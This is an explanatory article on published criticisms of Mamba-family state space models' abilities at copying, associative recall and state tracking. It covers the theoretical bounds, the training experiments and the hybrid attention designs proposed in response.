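# Criticisms of Tri Dao's state space models on recall, copying and state tracking

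## How Mamba remembers, and the three abilities in dispute

Mamba is a family of neural network designs for language models, which predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a text. Albert Gu, of Carnegie Mellon University, and Tri Dao, of Princeton University and the company Together AI, introduced it in December 2023 as an alternative to the transformer, the design behind most large language models. Mamba is a state space model (SSM), which reads a text one token at a time, updating a fixed-size set of numbers called the state at each step. Because the state never grows, Mamba can process long texts with relatively little computation and memory.

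The criticisms concern what Mamba loses in exchange for this efficiency. Jelassi, Brandfonbrener and colleagues argued in *Repeat After Me* (2024) that a model with a fixed state cannot reliably repeat a text that holds more information than the state does, and that such models are worse than transformers at looking things up in a text. Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal argued in *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models* (2024) that Mamba cannot follow certain sequences of changes, such as a long run of swaps, because of the way it updates its state. Neither group disputed that Mamba predicts ordinary text well. Gu and Dao reported in *Mamba* (2023), the first paper on this family of models, that a version with about 2.8 billion parameters matched transformers twice its size on standard language tests.

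### A growing cache and a fixed state

Each attention layer in a transformer turns every token into three lists of numbers, called a query, a key and a value. To process a new token, the layer compares that token's query with the key of every earlier token, converts the scores into weights that add up to one, and takes the weighted average of the values. Any earlier token can therefore contribute in full, however far back it is. But the model must keep all those keys and values in memory, in a store called the key-value (KV) cache. A text of 100,000 tokens leaves 100,000 entries in the cache for every attention layer. The work per new token also grows with the length of the text, so the total work of attention grows with the square of the length.

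An SSM has no such cache. It stores the same number of values after ten tokens as after a million, and each new token takes the same amount of computation. The difference in speed is small on short texts and very large on long ones. *Mamba-3 Part 1*, a blog post by the Mamba-3 team, gives timings for models of roughly 1 to 1.5 billion parameters processing 128 texts at once on one H100 graphics chip. With 512 tokens to read and 512 to write, a Llama transformer took 4.45 seconds and Mamba-2 took 4.66. With 16,384 of each, the transformer took 976.5 seconds and Mamba-2 took 149.

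Gu and Dao acknowledged this tradeoff from the start. They wrote that attention is both effective and inefficient because it does not compress the past at all, while a recurrent model (one that updates a state step by step) is only as good as its compression. In an interview that month with Lambert (2023), *Interviewing Tri Dao and Michael Poli of Together AI*, Dao described the KV cache as a state that keeps growing, and said that it is easier for a model with a larger state to do well. Gu and Dao therefore already accepted the premise behind the later criticism on copying and recall, but it was still unclear how much the compression would lose in practice.

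### The update rule

The rule is simplest in Mamba-2, the second model of the family. Lahoti, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Mamba-3*, set it out in a form that comes, with plainer letters, to this:

h_t = a_t h_(t-1) + d_t B_t x_t

y_t = C_t h_t

Here x_t is a single number, the input at step t in one channel. (A channel is one of the many numbers that represent a token.) The state for that channel is h_t, a list of N numbers, and h_(t-1) is the same list one step earlier. The factor a_t lies between 0 and 1 and sets how much of the old state the model keeps. B_t is a list of N numbers that determines where in the state the new input goes, and d_t, a positive number, sets how strongly the model writes it there. To read the state, the model multiplies each entry of h_t by the matching entry of C_t and adds the results to get the output y_t.

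The model computes d_t, B_t and C_t afresh from each token. Gu and Dao call this selection, and it was the main novelty of the first Mamba. The fading factor a_t equals e raised to the power d_t A, where A is a negative number. A large d_t therefore erases much of the old state and gives the current token a large weight. A d_t near zero leaves the state almost unchanged, so the model can skip a filler such as "um".

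If a_t stays at 0.9, a token's contribution shrinks by 10% at every step, so 35% of it is left after 10 steps, 12% after 20, and about 0.5% after 50. To retain a name for a thousand steps, the model has to keep a_t very close to 1. At 0.999, 37% would remain. But a_t multiplies the whole list h, so whatever else the model wrote there stays as well.

That matters because a state of N numbers has only N directions that do not interfere with one another. Take a state with N = 2 and ignore fading and d_t. The model writes the value 5 with B = (1, 0) and the value 7 with B = (0, 1), so the state is (5, 7). Reading with C = (1, 0) returns 5. The model then writes a third value, 4, but has no unused direction left, so it writes with B = (0.6, 0.8). The state becomes (7.4, 10.2), and the same reading returns 7.4 instead of 5, even though nothing has faded.

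In this example, B, C and x act like the key, query and value in attention. *Transformers are SSMs* (Dao and Gu, 2024) proves that the same layer can be computed either as a recurrence or as a simplified kind of attention, which omits the step that turns scores into weights and multiplies in the fading factors. Dao and Gu built Mamba-2 on this proof. But a transformer keeps each key and value separately, while the SSM adds them all into one state.

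The rule is also linear in the state, which will matter for state tracking. The model only scales the old state and adds something to it. A classical recurrent neural network (RNN) instead passes the state through a non-linear function, such as tanh, at every step. *M²RNN* (Mishra, Tan and colleagues, 2026) explains that this function blocks the usual method for processing all positions of a training text in parallel, which makes training much slower. Linearity is a large part of why Mamba is practical to train. *M²RNN*, which Dao also co-authored, proposes putting the non-linear step back in.

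### The three models and who made them

"Tri Dao's models" is shorthand for joint work. Gu and Dao listed themselves alphabetically as equal contributors to the first Mamba. In the interview with Lambert, Dao credited Gu with the state space line of work, the subject of Gu's doctoral thesis, and said his own focus was making such models more expressive and efficient on hardware. The two also contributed equally to Mamba-2, which followed in May 2024. Mamba-3, from March 2026, has eight authors. Aakash Lahoti, Kevin Li, Berlin Chen and Caitlin Wang are joint first authors, and Dao and Gu are joint advisers.

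From S4 to Mamba-2, the rule for carrying the state from one step to the next got simpler. S4, the earlier SSM by Gu and others from which Mamba descends, used a structured matrix of complex numbers. Mamba reduced this to a separate real factor for each entry of the state, and Mamba-2 reduced it to the single factor a_t above. Dao and Gu conceded that this last change slightly reduces what the model can express, but it lets the core layer run two to eight times faster in training than Mamba's and leaves room for a much larger state. Mamba-3 reverses the trend by adding rotations of the state.

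Little of the criticism singles out Mamba. Jelassi and colleagues' argument covers what they call generalized state space models, meaning any model with a finite set of possible states, a rule for moving from one to the next, and a rule for producing output from the current one. Their definition doesn't limit the number of parameters or the time an update takes, and it includes S4, linear attention and the LSTM, a recurrent network from 1997, as well as Mamba. Merrill and colleagues proved their result for both S4 and Mamba, as a counterpart to one already known for transformers. *Zoology* (Arora, Eyuboglu and colleagues, 2023) made recall a standard complaint, but it did not test Mamba. It appeared in the same month as the Mamba paper and examined three slightly older designs, H3, Hyena and RWKV (Dao had co-written the H3 paper).

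### What the first Mamba paper tested

Gu and Dao tested memory themselves, on two artificial tasks. In selective copying, the model reads a sequence with a few data tokens randomly scattered among noise tokens, then reproduces the data tokens in order. The spacing is random because an SSM whose B, C and d never change could copy regularly spaced tokens by counting steps, even though it can't treat noise and data differently. Gu and Dao found that a network with the older S4 layer inside the Mamba block reached 56.4% accuracy, while the same block with the selective layer reached 99.8%.

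In the other task, induction heads, the model must complete a pair it has seen before. If "Harry Potter" has appeared once, the model should follow the next "Harry" with "Potter". Gu and Dao trained small two-layer models on sequences of 256 tokens and tested them on sequences of up to 1,048,576. Mamba was perfect at every length. No other model stayed accurate beyond twice the training length, and the best transformer fell to 7% accuracy at 4,096 tokens. The transformers ran out of memory past 16,384 tokens. Gu and Dao claim, based on these results, that Mamba can "extrapolate solutions indefinitely long".

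This accurately reports the experiments, but the tasks require very little storage. In selective copying, the model had to retain 16 tokens from a sequence of 4,096, with a vocabulary of 16. Each token carries at most 4 bits, so the model had to store at most 64 bits, and every layer has at least 64 channels with a state in each. For induction heads, even a model that stored the latest successor of every token in the vocabulary would need only 16 times 4 bits, or 64. Lengthening the sequence only adds tokens to ignore. The tests show that selection works, in that Mamba can retain a few relevant items among a million irrelevant ones. They don't test what happens when most of the text is relevant.

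Arora and colleagues made much the same complaint about earlier recall tests in general. Those tests included only one query, at a fixed position, and used fewer than 50 distinct tokens, whereas real text requires many lookups at unpredictable positions, with a vocabulary of thousands.

Another experiment in the Mamba paper is more informative about capacity. Gu and Dao varied N on ordinary language modelling and measured perplexity, a score of how badly a model predicts text. Raising N from 1 to 16 lowered perplexity from 9.73 to 8.71 and added about 1% to the parameter count. With B and C held constant, the same increase lowered perplexity only from 9.88 to 9.81. A larger state therefore helps, provided the model can select what to store in it.

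### Copying, associative recall and state tracking

The rest of the dispute turns on three abilities, and each has an exact definition.

Copying means reproducing an input string exactly. In Jelassi and colleagues' version, the model reads a start marker, a string of L tokens such as "q f z a m", and then a marker that tells it to copy. It must then output the same L tokens in order, and one wrong token makes the whole answer wrong. Selective copying is a much easier task because nearly all of its input is noise.

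Associative recall means returning the value that came with a given key earlier in the text. For example, after "Ana 4417, Ben 2093, Caro 8851", the prompt "Ben" should produce 2093. Arora and colleagues defined a harder form, multi-query associative recall (MQAR), which has since become a standard test. Each MQAR sequence contains many lookups, because at every position the model must check whether the current token has occurred before and, if it has, output the token that followed it.

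State tracking means working out the present situation after a sequence of changes. For example, if a ball is under cup 1 and someone swaps cups 1 and 2, then cups 2 and 3, the ball ends up under cup 3. Merrill and colleagues define this algebraically. Each possible change is an element of a finite set with a rule for combining two changes into one, and the task is to combine a sequence of any length into a single result. The smallest interesting case is a light switch, with the two elements "leave it" and "flip it". Whether the light is on at the end depends on whether the number of flips is odd or even, which is called parity. A much harder case, the S5 word problem, is to combine rearrangements of five objects.

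Copying and recall are hard because the model's state must hold a lot of information. A random string of 300 letters contains about 1,400 bits, and a directory of 100 random four-digit numbers about 1,300. Any entry in the directory might be requested, so the model has to store them all. Both figures grow in proportion to the length of the text. State tracking needs far less storage. The light switch takes one bit, and five objects have 120 possible arrangements, so 7 bits are enough to record the current one, however many swaps there have been. State tracking is hard because the model must compute the right new state from the old one at every step. The Mamba-2 rule hints at this difficulty, since multiplying by a number between 0 and 1 can shrink what is in the state but can never reverse its sign.

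Results from other designs support the distinction between storage and state tracking. Merrill and colleagues found that both transformers, which keep every token, and Mamba failed to learn to compose long sequences of rearrangements with a fixed number of layers, while a simple RNN needed only one layer. Non-linear RNNs with small states can track state, but in experiments by Mishra and colleagues they scored about 20 points below Mamba-2 and Gated DeltaNet, a rival fixed-state layer, at retrieving facts from real documents. The team attributes the gap to the size of the state.

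The separation is imperfect, because models can use the same amount of state well or badly. Gated DeltaNet can overwrite the value stored under a key, while Mamba-2 can only fade its whole state and add to it, and Mishra and colleagues credit Gated DeltaNet's style of update with significant gains in recall. *Mamba-3 Part 1* likewise reports that one variant of the model got better at retrieval with no increase in state size. A better update rule can therefore improve recall somewhat, but it cannot make 64 bits of state hold 1,400 bits of text.

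## Copying and recall: what a fixed-size memory cannot hold

Jelassi and colleagues proved, mostly by counting, that any model with a fixed-size state fails at copying once the text is long enough. Suppose a model has read a random string and reached the marker where copying begins. From then on, each token it writes depends only on its state, and each new state depends only on the previous state and the token just written. If the model always picks its most probable token, the state at the marker therefore determines the whole answer. If two strings leave the model in the same state, it gives both the same answer, which is wrong for at least one of them. To copy every string, the model needs a separate state for each.

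But a state with a fixed number of bits can take only a fixed number of values. Call that number |S|, and let D be the size of the alphabet and L the length of the string. There are D^L possible strings, and the model can copy at most |S| of them. If all strings are equally likely, then

error ≥ 1 − |S| / D^L

A model with a 10-bit state can distinguish at most 1,024 strings. There are 17,576 three-letter strings, so the model copies at least 94% of them wrongly. With four letters there are 456,976 strings, and the error rate is above 99.7%. Each additional random letter requires another 4.7 bits of state, and a model whose state is one bit too small copies at least half the strings wrongly.

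The proof covers every model with a fixed-size state, so adding parameters or improving the update rule would not help. *The Impossibility Triangle of Long-Context Modeling* (2026) applies the same kind of bound to newer designs, including Titans, whose memory is a small neural network that keeps training as the model processes text. The bound assumes random strings, which cannot be compressed. Ordinary English is fairly predictable, so a state of the same size could hold more of it.

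### How a transformer copies

The bound doesn't apply to a transformer, because its cache grows with the text. Jelassi and colleagues constructed a two-layer transformer that copies by matching n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive tokens. With n = 2 and the input "q f z a m", a model that has just written "q f" finds that pair in the input and writes the token that follows it, "z". It then looks up "f z" and writes "a". The first layer labels every position with the n tokens before it. The second compares those labels with the n tokens the model has just written, and copies the token at the position that matches.

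This fails only if an n-gram occurs twice, because the n-gram then doesn't identify a single place to copy from. For random strings, the probability of a repeat is below L²/D^n. With 300 letters, that is about 20% for n = 4 and under 1% for n = 5. A slightly larger n is therefore enough for a much longer text, and the network's width needs to grow only with the logarithm of the length. The cache still grows in proportion to the length, as it must in any model that copies, by the counting argument. The transformer stores more text than an SSM does, but it doesn't store it more compactly.

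Trained transformers seem to learn a similar method. When Jelassi and colleagues put repeated n-grams in the test strings, one transformer's accuracy held steady for repeats of up to four tokens and began to fall at five.

### Small models trained to copy

The proofs concern what a network could do with ideal weights, and training may not find those weights. Jelassi and colleagues therefore trained transformers and Mamba models, each with about 160 million parameters, to copy random strings of letters. Mamba needed about 100 times as many examples as the transformers to learn strings of up to 300 letters, but only about 10 times as many for strings of up to 30.

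They also tested the models on longer strings than any in training. Every model learned to copy strings of up to 50 letters perfectly, and the test strings had up to 1,000. Mamba's accuracy dropped to zero almost as soon as the strings got longer than 50. The transformers' accuracy fell more gradually, at rates that depended on how they represented position. One transformer, in which some attention heads could attend only to the last few tokens, still copied almost perfectly at 1,000 letters.

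Another experiment varied how much the model had to remember. The task was to find a short run of letters in a string and output the letters that followed it. When the run was given after the string, the model had to remember the entire string. Mamba, trained on strings of up to 30 letters, did poorly on anything longer, while the transformers lost only a little accuracy at lengths up to 100. When the run was given first, the model could remember it and ignore whatever didn't match. Mamba then handled longer strings perfectly and beat two of the transformer variants. Since the two versions of the task are otherwise so similar, this is good evidence that memory was at least part of the problem.

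### Pretrained language models

Jelassi and colleagues then tested models trained on ordinary text, comparing Mamba with Pythia, a family of transformers, at sizes from 410 million to 2.8 billion parameters. Both families were trained on the same text collection, the Pile, and Mamba was generally slightly better at predicting it.

In one copying test, each model received two copies of a passage from the web and the first word of a third copy, which it had to complete. The smallest Pythia model did far better than the largest Mamba model. Shuffling the words of each passage made both families worse, but it hurt Mamba more, and even the largest Mamba model never reproduced a shuffled 300-token passage correctly.

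In the phone-book test, the model read a list of lines such as "John Powell: 609-323-7777" and then had to give the number for one name. Once the list had about 70 entries, the 410-million-parameter Pythia beat the 2.8-billion-parameter Mamba. The most realistic test was SQuAD, a set of questions about short passages. The two 2.8-billion-parameter models did about equally well on short paragraphs, but Mamba's scores fell faster as the paragraphs got longer. That comparison used only 50 questions, because few paragraphs have the same length.

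All of this concerns the first Mamba. An 8-billion-parameter Mamba-2 took a phone-book test a few months later.

### Many lookups at once

MQAR requires many lookups rather than the single one in a phone-book question. In a typical example, the model reads "A 4 B 3 C 6 F 1 E 2" and then the keys A, C, F, E and B, and must answer 4, 6, 1, 2 and 3. The pairs differ in every sequence, so the model can't learn them in training. *Memory by Design* (2026) still uses the original program to generate the sequences, with a vocabulary of 8,192 tokens.

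Arora and colleagues devised MQAR in *Zoology* to explain why gated convolutions predicted text worse than attention despite perfect scores on older, single-query recall tests. They had found this gap by training 17 language models, and they count H3, Hyena and RWKV as gated convolutions. Most of the gap came from tokens that completed a pair already seen in the text, such as "Rice" in a second mention of "Tim Rice". Leaving out pairs that were common in the training data, the team found that these tokens made up 6.4% of the text and accounted for 82% of the gap on average. On them, an attention model with 70 million parameters had a perplexity of 2.41, against 3.43 for a Hyena model 20 times its size.

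One test added three attention layers to a gated convolution model of about 360 million parameters and applied them only to tokens that had appeared earlier in the text. Perplexity on the recall tokens fell from 5.98 to 2.35, close to a full transformer's 1.98. Applying attention to random tokens didn't help.

However, the explanation in *Zoology* does not apply to Mamba. A gated convolution combines tokens using weights that depend on the distance between them, not their content, so it struggles when the distance between a key and its repetition varies. Mamba computes B and C from each token, so it can match keys at any distance, but like the older designs it has a fixed-size state.

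In *Simple linear attention language models balance the recall-throughput tradeoff*, Arora, Eyuboglu and colleagues (2024) trained six designs, including Mamba, on MQAR with different state sizes. Within each design, a larger state almost always improved recall. Recall also differed between designs with equal state sizes, and among the designs that already existed, Mamba recalled the most with a small state. The team also proved that the state a recurrent model needs for MQAR grows at least in proportion to the length of the input, a result similar to the theorem on copying.

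The team then trained language models with about 1.3 billion parameters on 10 billion tokens of the Pile. One was Based, their own design, which combines linear attention with exact attention over a short window of recent tokens.

| Measure | Transformer | Based | Mamba |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity on the Pile (lower is better) | 7.26 | 7.43 | 7.48 |
| Short common-sense questions, accuracy | 47.6% | 46.7% | 46.8% |
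| Extracting facts from FDA documents, accuracy | 73.2% | 24.4% | 12.9% |
| Extracting facts from web pages (SWDE), accuracy | 42.0% | 30.8% | 25.9% |
| Questions about a passage (SQuAD), F1 score | 36.2 | 30.5 | 28.2 |
| Tokens generated per millisecond | 1.0 | 24.3 | 25.7 |

Mamba nearly matched the transformer on perplexity and common-sense questions but scored 60 points lower on the FDA documents. It also generated text about 26 times as fast. The case for Mamba had rested on results like those in the first two rows, from which one could hardly have predicted the third. Ten billion tokens is little training for models of this size, so the gaps might be different in fully trained models.

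In *On the Recall Scaling Laws in Mamba*, Koren, Ben-Kish and colleagues (2026) worked out how much state MQAR takes. Trained Mamba models get past the limit of N separate directions by giving the keys directions that are nearly at right angles, and there can be far more than N of those. Each lookup then picks up small errors from the other keys, but these errors mostly cancel out. With this method, the state has to grow in proportion to the number of pairs but only with the logarithm of the vocabulary. Doubling the number of pairs doubles the state needed, while doubling the vocabulary from 1,024 tokens to 2,048 adds just 10%. Koren and colleagues also proved that no fixed-state model can do better than this by more than a constant factor.

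### Failures far below the limit

The theorem on copying is sound, but it doesn't explain the accompanying experiments, because the models failed long before their states were full. The Mamba that Jelassi and colleagues trained to copy had 24 layers, a width of 1,024 and N = 32, so its state held at least 786,000 numbers. At 16 bits each, those numbers could store more than 2.6 million random letters. A network can't use every bit, but this model broke down on strings barely longer than 50, far below that capacity.

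Jelassi and colleagues calculated that even 1,000 32-bit numbers could store about 2,000 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000, and they acknowledged that the large pretrained Mambas had enough bits for the passages they failed to copy. They concluded that the transformer's architecture makes copying easier to learn. Their tuning also suggests that capacity was not the obstacle, since they tried values of N from 16 to 256 and 32 worked best.

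The shuffled text is also weaker evidence about capacity than it looks. Jelassi and colleagues attributed Mamba's larger drop to its fixed state, since shuffled text is harder to compress. But 300 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000 can be stored in fewer than 4,700 bits in any order. A model with ample capacity but imprecise recall would show the same drop, because it can use context to guess poorly remembered words in normal text but not in shuffled text.

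Trockman, Harutyunyan and colleagues (2024) showed in *Mimetic Initialization Helps State Space Models Learn to Recall* that part of the trouble was training. They changed only the initial weights. They set the fading factor close to 1, so that the state barely fades at first, and made B and C similar, so that the model reads from roughly the direction in which it wrote a related token. With this initialization, a Mamba-2 with N = 32 copied about as well as one with N = 512 and the usual initialization. Models with the usual initialization had difficulty copying strings of 1,000 tokens, while those with the new one could handle about 4,000.

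The same experiments also give some support to the capacity argument. With the usual initialization, a larger state hardly increased the length of string that Mamba-2 could copy, but with the new one, that length rose steadily with state size. Capacity therefore began to matter once training difficulties no longer limited copying. Even then, the models could not copy strings many times longer than those in training.

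Okpekpe and Orvieto (2025), in *Revisiting associative recall in modern recurrent models*, reran the copying task and found that Mamba learned it only within a narrow range of learning rates (the size of the adjustments made in training), while transformers learned it across a wide range. Jelassi and colleagues had tried three learning rates for Mamba. Mamba's accuracy also depended on its shape. Jelassi and colleagues had given Mamba 24 layers of width 1,024 to match the transformer's parameter count, and in the rerun a Mamba of that shape reached 16% accuracy. A Mamba with the same 150 million parameters but 12 layers of width 1,408 reached 100%, as did the transformer. If N was the same for both Mambas, the one that succeeded had the smaller total state.

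Okpekpe and Orvieto found the same sensitivity on MQAR, where a well-tuned Mamba could handle sequences much longer than its width. They infer that the two architectures differ mainly in how they train, not in what they can express. That goes too far, because the counting bound means a long enough text will always exceed the capacity of a fixed state, however well the model is trained. But their results do make the hundredfold gap in training examples a poor measure of what Mamba's memory can hold, since the gap may be due more to the settings.

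Memory size may not be the obstacle when a model knows what to look up before it reads the text. In *Beyond State Capacity*, Yarden, Ben-Artzy and Schwartz (2026) told two Mamba-2 models with 7 to 8 billion parameters whose number to find before giving them a phone book, so the models had to retain only one number. Accuracy still fell as the book got longer. Putting the word "target" in front of the right entry more than doubled one model's accuracy on long books, although the amount to remember was the same.

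Yarden and colleagues traced the failure to d_t, which sets how strongly the model writes each token into the state. Each layer computes d_t from its own representation of the token, and in the first layers the digits of the right number look much like any other digits. Information that they belong to the named person took nearly ten layers to build up and several more to show up in d_t. By then, the digits had already passed through some of the layers that needed to store them. When the team manually raised d_t for those ten digits alone, accuracy became nearly perfect.

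The small Mamba in Jelassi and colleagues' key-first test did not have this difficulty, perhaps because it was trained only on that task. Yarden and colleagues leave open whether the cause is ordinary language training or the model's design, which computes d_t from one token at a time. If the cause is the design, a larger state alone will not fix the problem.

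## The answer on recall: larger states and a few attention layers

Dao and his co-authors have answered the criticism on recall by making the state larger and by putting a few attention layers back into the model.

### Making the state larger

The first Mamba had N = 16, and raising N slowed it down in proportion. The obstacle was the fading factors. When token i reads what token j wrote, each of the N entries has faded by its own amount, so the model has to treat the entries separately. In Mamba-2, Dao and Gu gave all N entries one shared factor. Leaving d_t aside, token j then contributes this much to the output at token i:

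(a_i × ... × a_(j+1)) × (C_i · B_j) × x_j

The first part is a single number for the fading, and the second measures how well C_i matches B_j. A graphics chip can compute the matches for every pair of tokens in a block with one matrix multiplication, which it has dedicated circuits for. Groups of 64 or 128 channels share their factors, so one table of matches serves the whole group. The model processes the text block by block, passing the state from each block to the next. This allowed a state at least eight times the size of Mamba's with little loss of speed.

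Dao and Gu tested the larger state on a hard version of MQAR, with longer sequences and smaller models than usual. Mamba did poorly, while Mamba-2 did well in every setting and improved each time they raised N, from 16 to 64 and then to 256. But Mamba-2 also clearly beat Mamba when both had N = 16, and Dao and Gu wrote that they did not know which change was responsible. Mamba-2 also beat ordinary attention. Storage can't explain that result, since attention keeps every pair, so the test evidently also measures how easily a small model learns the task.

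A larger state raises the limit on recall but doesn't remove it. Koren and colleagues showed that the state MQAR requires grows with the number of pairs.

With Mamba-3, Lahoti and colleagues tried to get more out of a state of the same size. They found that, in models of 440 million parameters, Mamba-3 predicted text better than a Mamba-2 with twice the state. They then tested recall in models of 1.5 billion parameters, trained on texts of 2,048 tokens. In some tests, the model had to retrieve facts from real documents. In others, called needle tests, it had to find one item planted in a long irrelevant text. The table gives accuracy in percent and includes one of the three needle tests. The hybrids have one attention layer for every five Mamba layers.

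| Model | Web pages (SWDE) | FDA documents | Needle, 2,048 tokens | Needle, 4,096 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 48.9 | 58.4 | 100.0 | 0.0 |
| Mamba-2 | 30.7 | 23.7 | 53.8 | 11.8 |
| Mamba-3 | 28.5 | 23.4 | 95.4 | 50.6 |
| Hybrid with Mamba-2 | 58.2 | 71.0 | 98.8 | 0.0 |
| Hybrid with Mamba-3 | 58.5 | 65.9 | 100.0 | 9.4 |
| Hybrid with Mamba-3 and an extra normalization step | 58.6 | 52.4 | 100.0 | 96.0 |

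Mamba-3 did far better than Mamba-2 on this needle test. On another, it did slightly worse within the training length (81.4% against 87.4% at 2,048 tokens) and better only on longer texts. It did no better than Mamba-2 on real documents, where both pure models stayed about 20 points below the transformer on SWDE and 35 points below on the FDA documents. The transformer scored zero at 4,096 tokens even though its cache still held the planted item. That text was twice as long as any in training, and Lahoti and colleagues suspect that the transformer's method of encoding positions caused the failure.

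### What a large state costs

A large state also takes time to move in and out of memory. Liou, Nover and colleagues, including Dao, measured this in *ReplaySSM* (2026) using Nemotron-3-Super, NVIDIA's hybrid model with 120 billion parameters. For each new token, every Mamba-2 layer loads its whole state, changes it slightly and stores it again. One layer's state takes 4 megabytes per text, as much as an attention layer's cache for about 8,000 tokens, partly because the model stores the state at four times the precision of the cache. The model has five Mamba-2 layers for each attention layer, and it both reads and writes the state but only reads the cache. The Mamba-2 layers therefore move more data than the attention layers until the text reaches about 5 × 2 × 8,000 = 80,000 tokens.

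In timings with 256 texts processed at once, the state updates remained the slowest part of the model up to about 100,000 tokens. By the same arithmetic, doubling N would raise the 80,000-token figure to 160,000. Lahoti and colleagues timed the core Mamba-2 step and found that going from N = 64 to N = 128 raised the time per token from 0.127 to 0.203 milliseconds.

Liou and colleagues reduce memory traffic by writing the state back only once every 16 tokens. In between, the model keeps the recent inputs in a small buffer and computes each output from the old state plus the buffer. This roughly halves the traffic, and it made four hybrid models 1.20 to 1.47 times as fast at generating text. The model still has to read the whole state for every token. *SketchSSM* (2026) aims to reduce this by reading from a compact summary instead. Until reading the state takes less time, enlarging it to improve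 recall will sacrifice some of the speed that made SSMs attractive.

### Putting some attention back

Hybrids are older than Mamba. H3, a 2022 model that Dao helped develop, had hybrid versions with up to 2.7 billion parameters. Jelassi and colleagues ended their critique by recommending hybrids that give an SSM some way to look back at its input.

In the Mamba-2 paper, Dao and Gu replaced some of the Mamba-2 layers in a 48-layer, 350-million-parameter model with attention. Perplexity was 8.60 with no attention layers, 8.38 with one and 8.26 with six, but rose to 8.50 with 24. A pure transformer scored 8.68. They suggested that the SSM layers do the general processing while the attention layers retrieve earlier tokens, so the model doesn't have to compress the whole text into its state.

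A much larger NVIDIA study, with Dao and Gu among its authors, followed within weeks. In *An Empirical Study of Mamba-based Language Models*, Waleffe, Byeon and colleagues (2024) compared a transformer, a Mamba and a Mamba-2, each with about 8 billion parameters and trained on the same data. Both SSMs had N = 128. The three models scored nearly the same on five tests of common sense and school science.

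The two models were far apart on MMLU, a set of exam questions with four options each. With five solved examples in the prompt, and after 1.1 trillion tokens of training, the transformer scored 46.3% and Mamba-2 29.2%, not much better than guessing. Most of that gap came from the format. When the team removed the options from the prompt and had the models rate the text of each answer, the transformer scored 39.2% and Mamba-2 38.2%. Mamba-2 had learned the facts but had trouble connecting an answer to its letter. After 3.5 trillion tokens of training, the gap in the standard format had nearly closed, with the transformer at 50.1% and Mamba-2 at 48.7%.

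More training did not fix the SSMs' errors on the phone-book test. The transformer was almost perfect up to 4,096 tokens, its training length. The SSMs began to make mistakes at around 500 tokens, and even the Mamba-2 with the longer training could not reliably give the right phone number beyond 1,000 tokens. The wrong answers often had several digits correct and in the right place, which Waleffe and colleagues call fuzzy memory. An N eight times that of the first Mamba had not been enough, and the model again failed long before its state reached the theoretical limit. Its 56 layers together carried about 59 million numbers, while a phone book of 1,000 tokens contains at most 18,000 bits.

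The team then built a hybrid with 24 Mamba-2 layers, 4 attention layers and 28 layers that process each token separately. They chose this proportion of attention layers because smaller models predicted text best when about 8% of their layers were attention. After 3.5 trillion tokens of training, the hybrid beat the transformer on all 12 standard tests, by 2.65 points on average, and scored 53.6% on MMLU. It also had perfect accuracy on the phone-book test up to 5,500 tokens. After further training on long texts, another version handled phone books of more than 150,000 tokens. Waleffe and colleagues predicted that the hybrid would generate text up to eight times as fast as the transformer for long inputs.

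The hybrid did worse than the transformer on questions that require facts from several documents. On one such test, HotpotQA, the hybrid scored 42.2 and the transformer 48.6 when both were trained for inputs of 16,000 tokens. The relevant paragraphs sat among random Wikipedia passages, and the question came last. Waleffe and colleagues suspect that irrelevant documents confuse the SSM layers, perhaps because the long training texts consisted of unrelated documents joined together. That explanation is uncertain, because the hybrid won 44.0 to 37.3 on another version of HotpotQA, where the filler came from the HotpotQA dataset itself. The hybrid was also more sensitive to the wording of the prompt. On a third test, small wording changes moved its score between 10.6 and 16.2, while the transformer's score stayed between 15.3 and 17.7.

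The main result held for Mamba-3, whose hybrid with one attention layer in six beat the transformer on both SWDE and the FDA documents. Mamba-3's own improvements mattered less here, since the hybrid with the older Mamba-2 layers did even better on the FDA documents. An extra normalization step raised the needle score at 4,096 tokens from 9.4% to 96.0% but lowered the FDA score by 13.5 points. Lahoti and colleagues call the behaviour of hybrids complex and often unintuitive.

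### How much the hybrids concede

Dao and Gu have conceded that pure SSMs are weak at recall. They co-authored a study that confirmed the phone-book failure in a model three times the size of the largest one Jelassi and colleagues had tested. Lahoti and colleagues, with Dao and Gu as advisers, attribute the weakness to the fixed size of the state and predict that layers with such a state will appear mostly in hybrids.

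Hybrids have a growing cache, so their success isn't evidence against the copying theorem either. But the theorem doesn't establish how many layers need such a cache, and four were enough in a 56-layer hybrid. The transformer in the NVIDIA study had 32 attention layers, so the hybrid needs an eighth of the cache if each layer stores the same amount per token. The hybrid keeps most of Mamba's memory savings, though its cache still grows in proportion to the length of the text.

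### Which part of a hybrid does the recalling

Dao and Gu's guess that attention does the retrieving now has direct support. In *What Attention Recalls and Recurrence Controls in Hybrid Language Models*, Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues (2026) gave trained hybrid models a text, then deleted either the KV cache or the recurrent state before asking a question. One text was a dictionary of 15 to 30 entries. Falcon-H1-3B, which runs Mamba and attention side by side, answered every question correctly with both memories intact, 64% with only the cache, and none with only the state. Qwen3.5-4B, which uses Gated DeltaNet (GDN), answered 89% correctly with only the cache and none with only the state.

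The state mattered more than the cache for following an instruction to answer in another language. Falcon-H1-3B did so 79% of the time with only the state and 1% with only the cache. With only the cache, several of the models could often name the requested language but kept answering in English.

Deleting one memory puts a model in a condition absent from its training, which might itself cause failures. Afendulev and colleagues therefore also combined the cache from one text with the state from another. In at least 99% of cases, both models output the dictionary value from the text that supplied the cache, in the language requested by the text that supplied the state. The roles of cache and state were less distinct in some larger models. Falcon-H1-34B produced both the correct value and the correct language only about 70% of the time.

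Mamba layers can recall some things, since pure Mamba models manage short lists. The zero for the state alone probably arises because a hybrid learns to use attention for exact lookup, which attention does better. The state still holds something like the fuzzy memory in the NVIDIA study. After a list such as "bed, rest, pillow, dream", Qwen3.5-4B usually answered that the word "sleep" had appeared when it had only its state, but never when it had only its cache.

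Cooper, Diakonikolas and colleagues (2026), in *Expressivity-Efficiency Tradeoffs for Hybrid Sequence Models*, proved that dividing the work this way can save memory. Their selective copying task differs from Gu and Dao's task of the same name. The text contains ordinary tokens and number tokens, and the last number sets how far back from the end the model must look. If the last number is 3, the answer is the third token from the end.

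A pure SSM has to store as many recent tokens as the largest possible number, because any of them may be needed. Attention can look up the right token, but it may have to search the whole text for the latest number, which can be anywhere. In the hybrid, a Mamba layer keeps the latest number in its state, and an attention layer uses it to pick out the right token. The attention layer therefore only has to reach back as far as the largest possible number.

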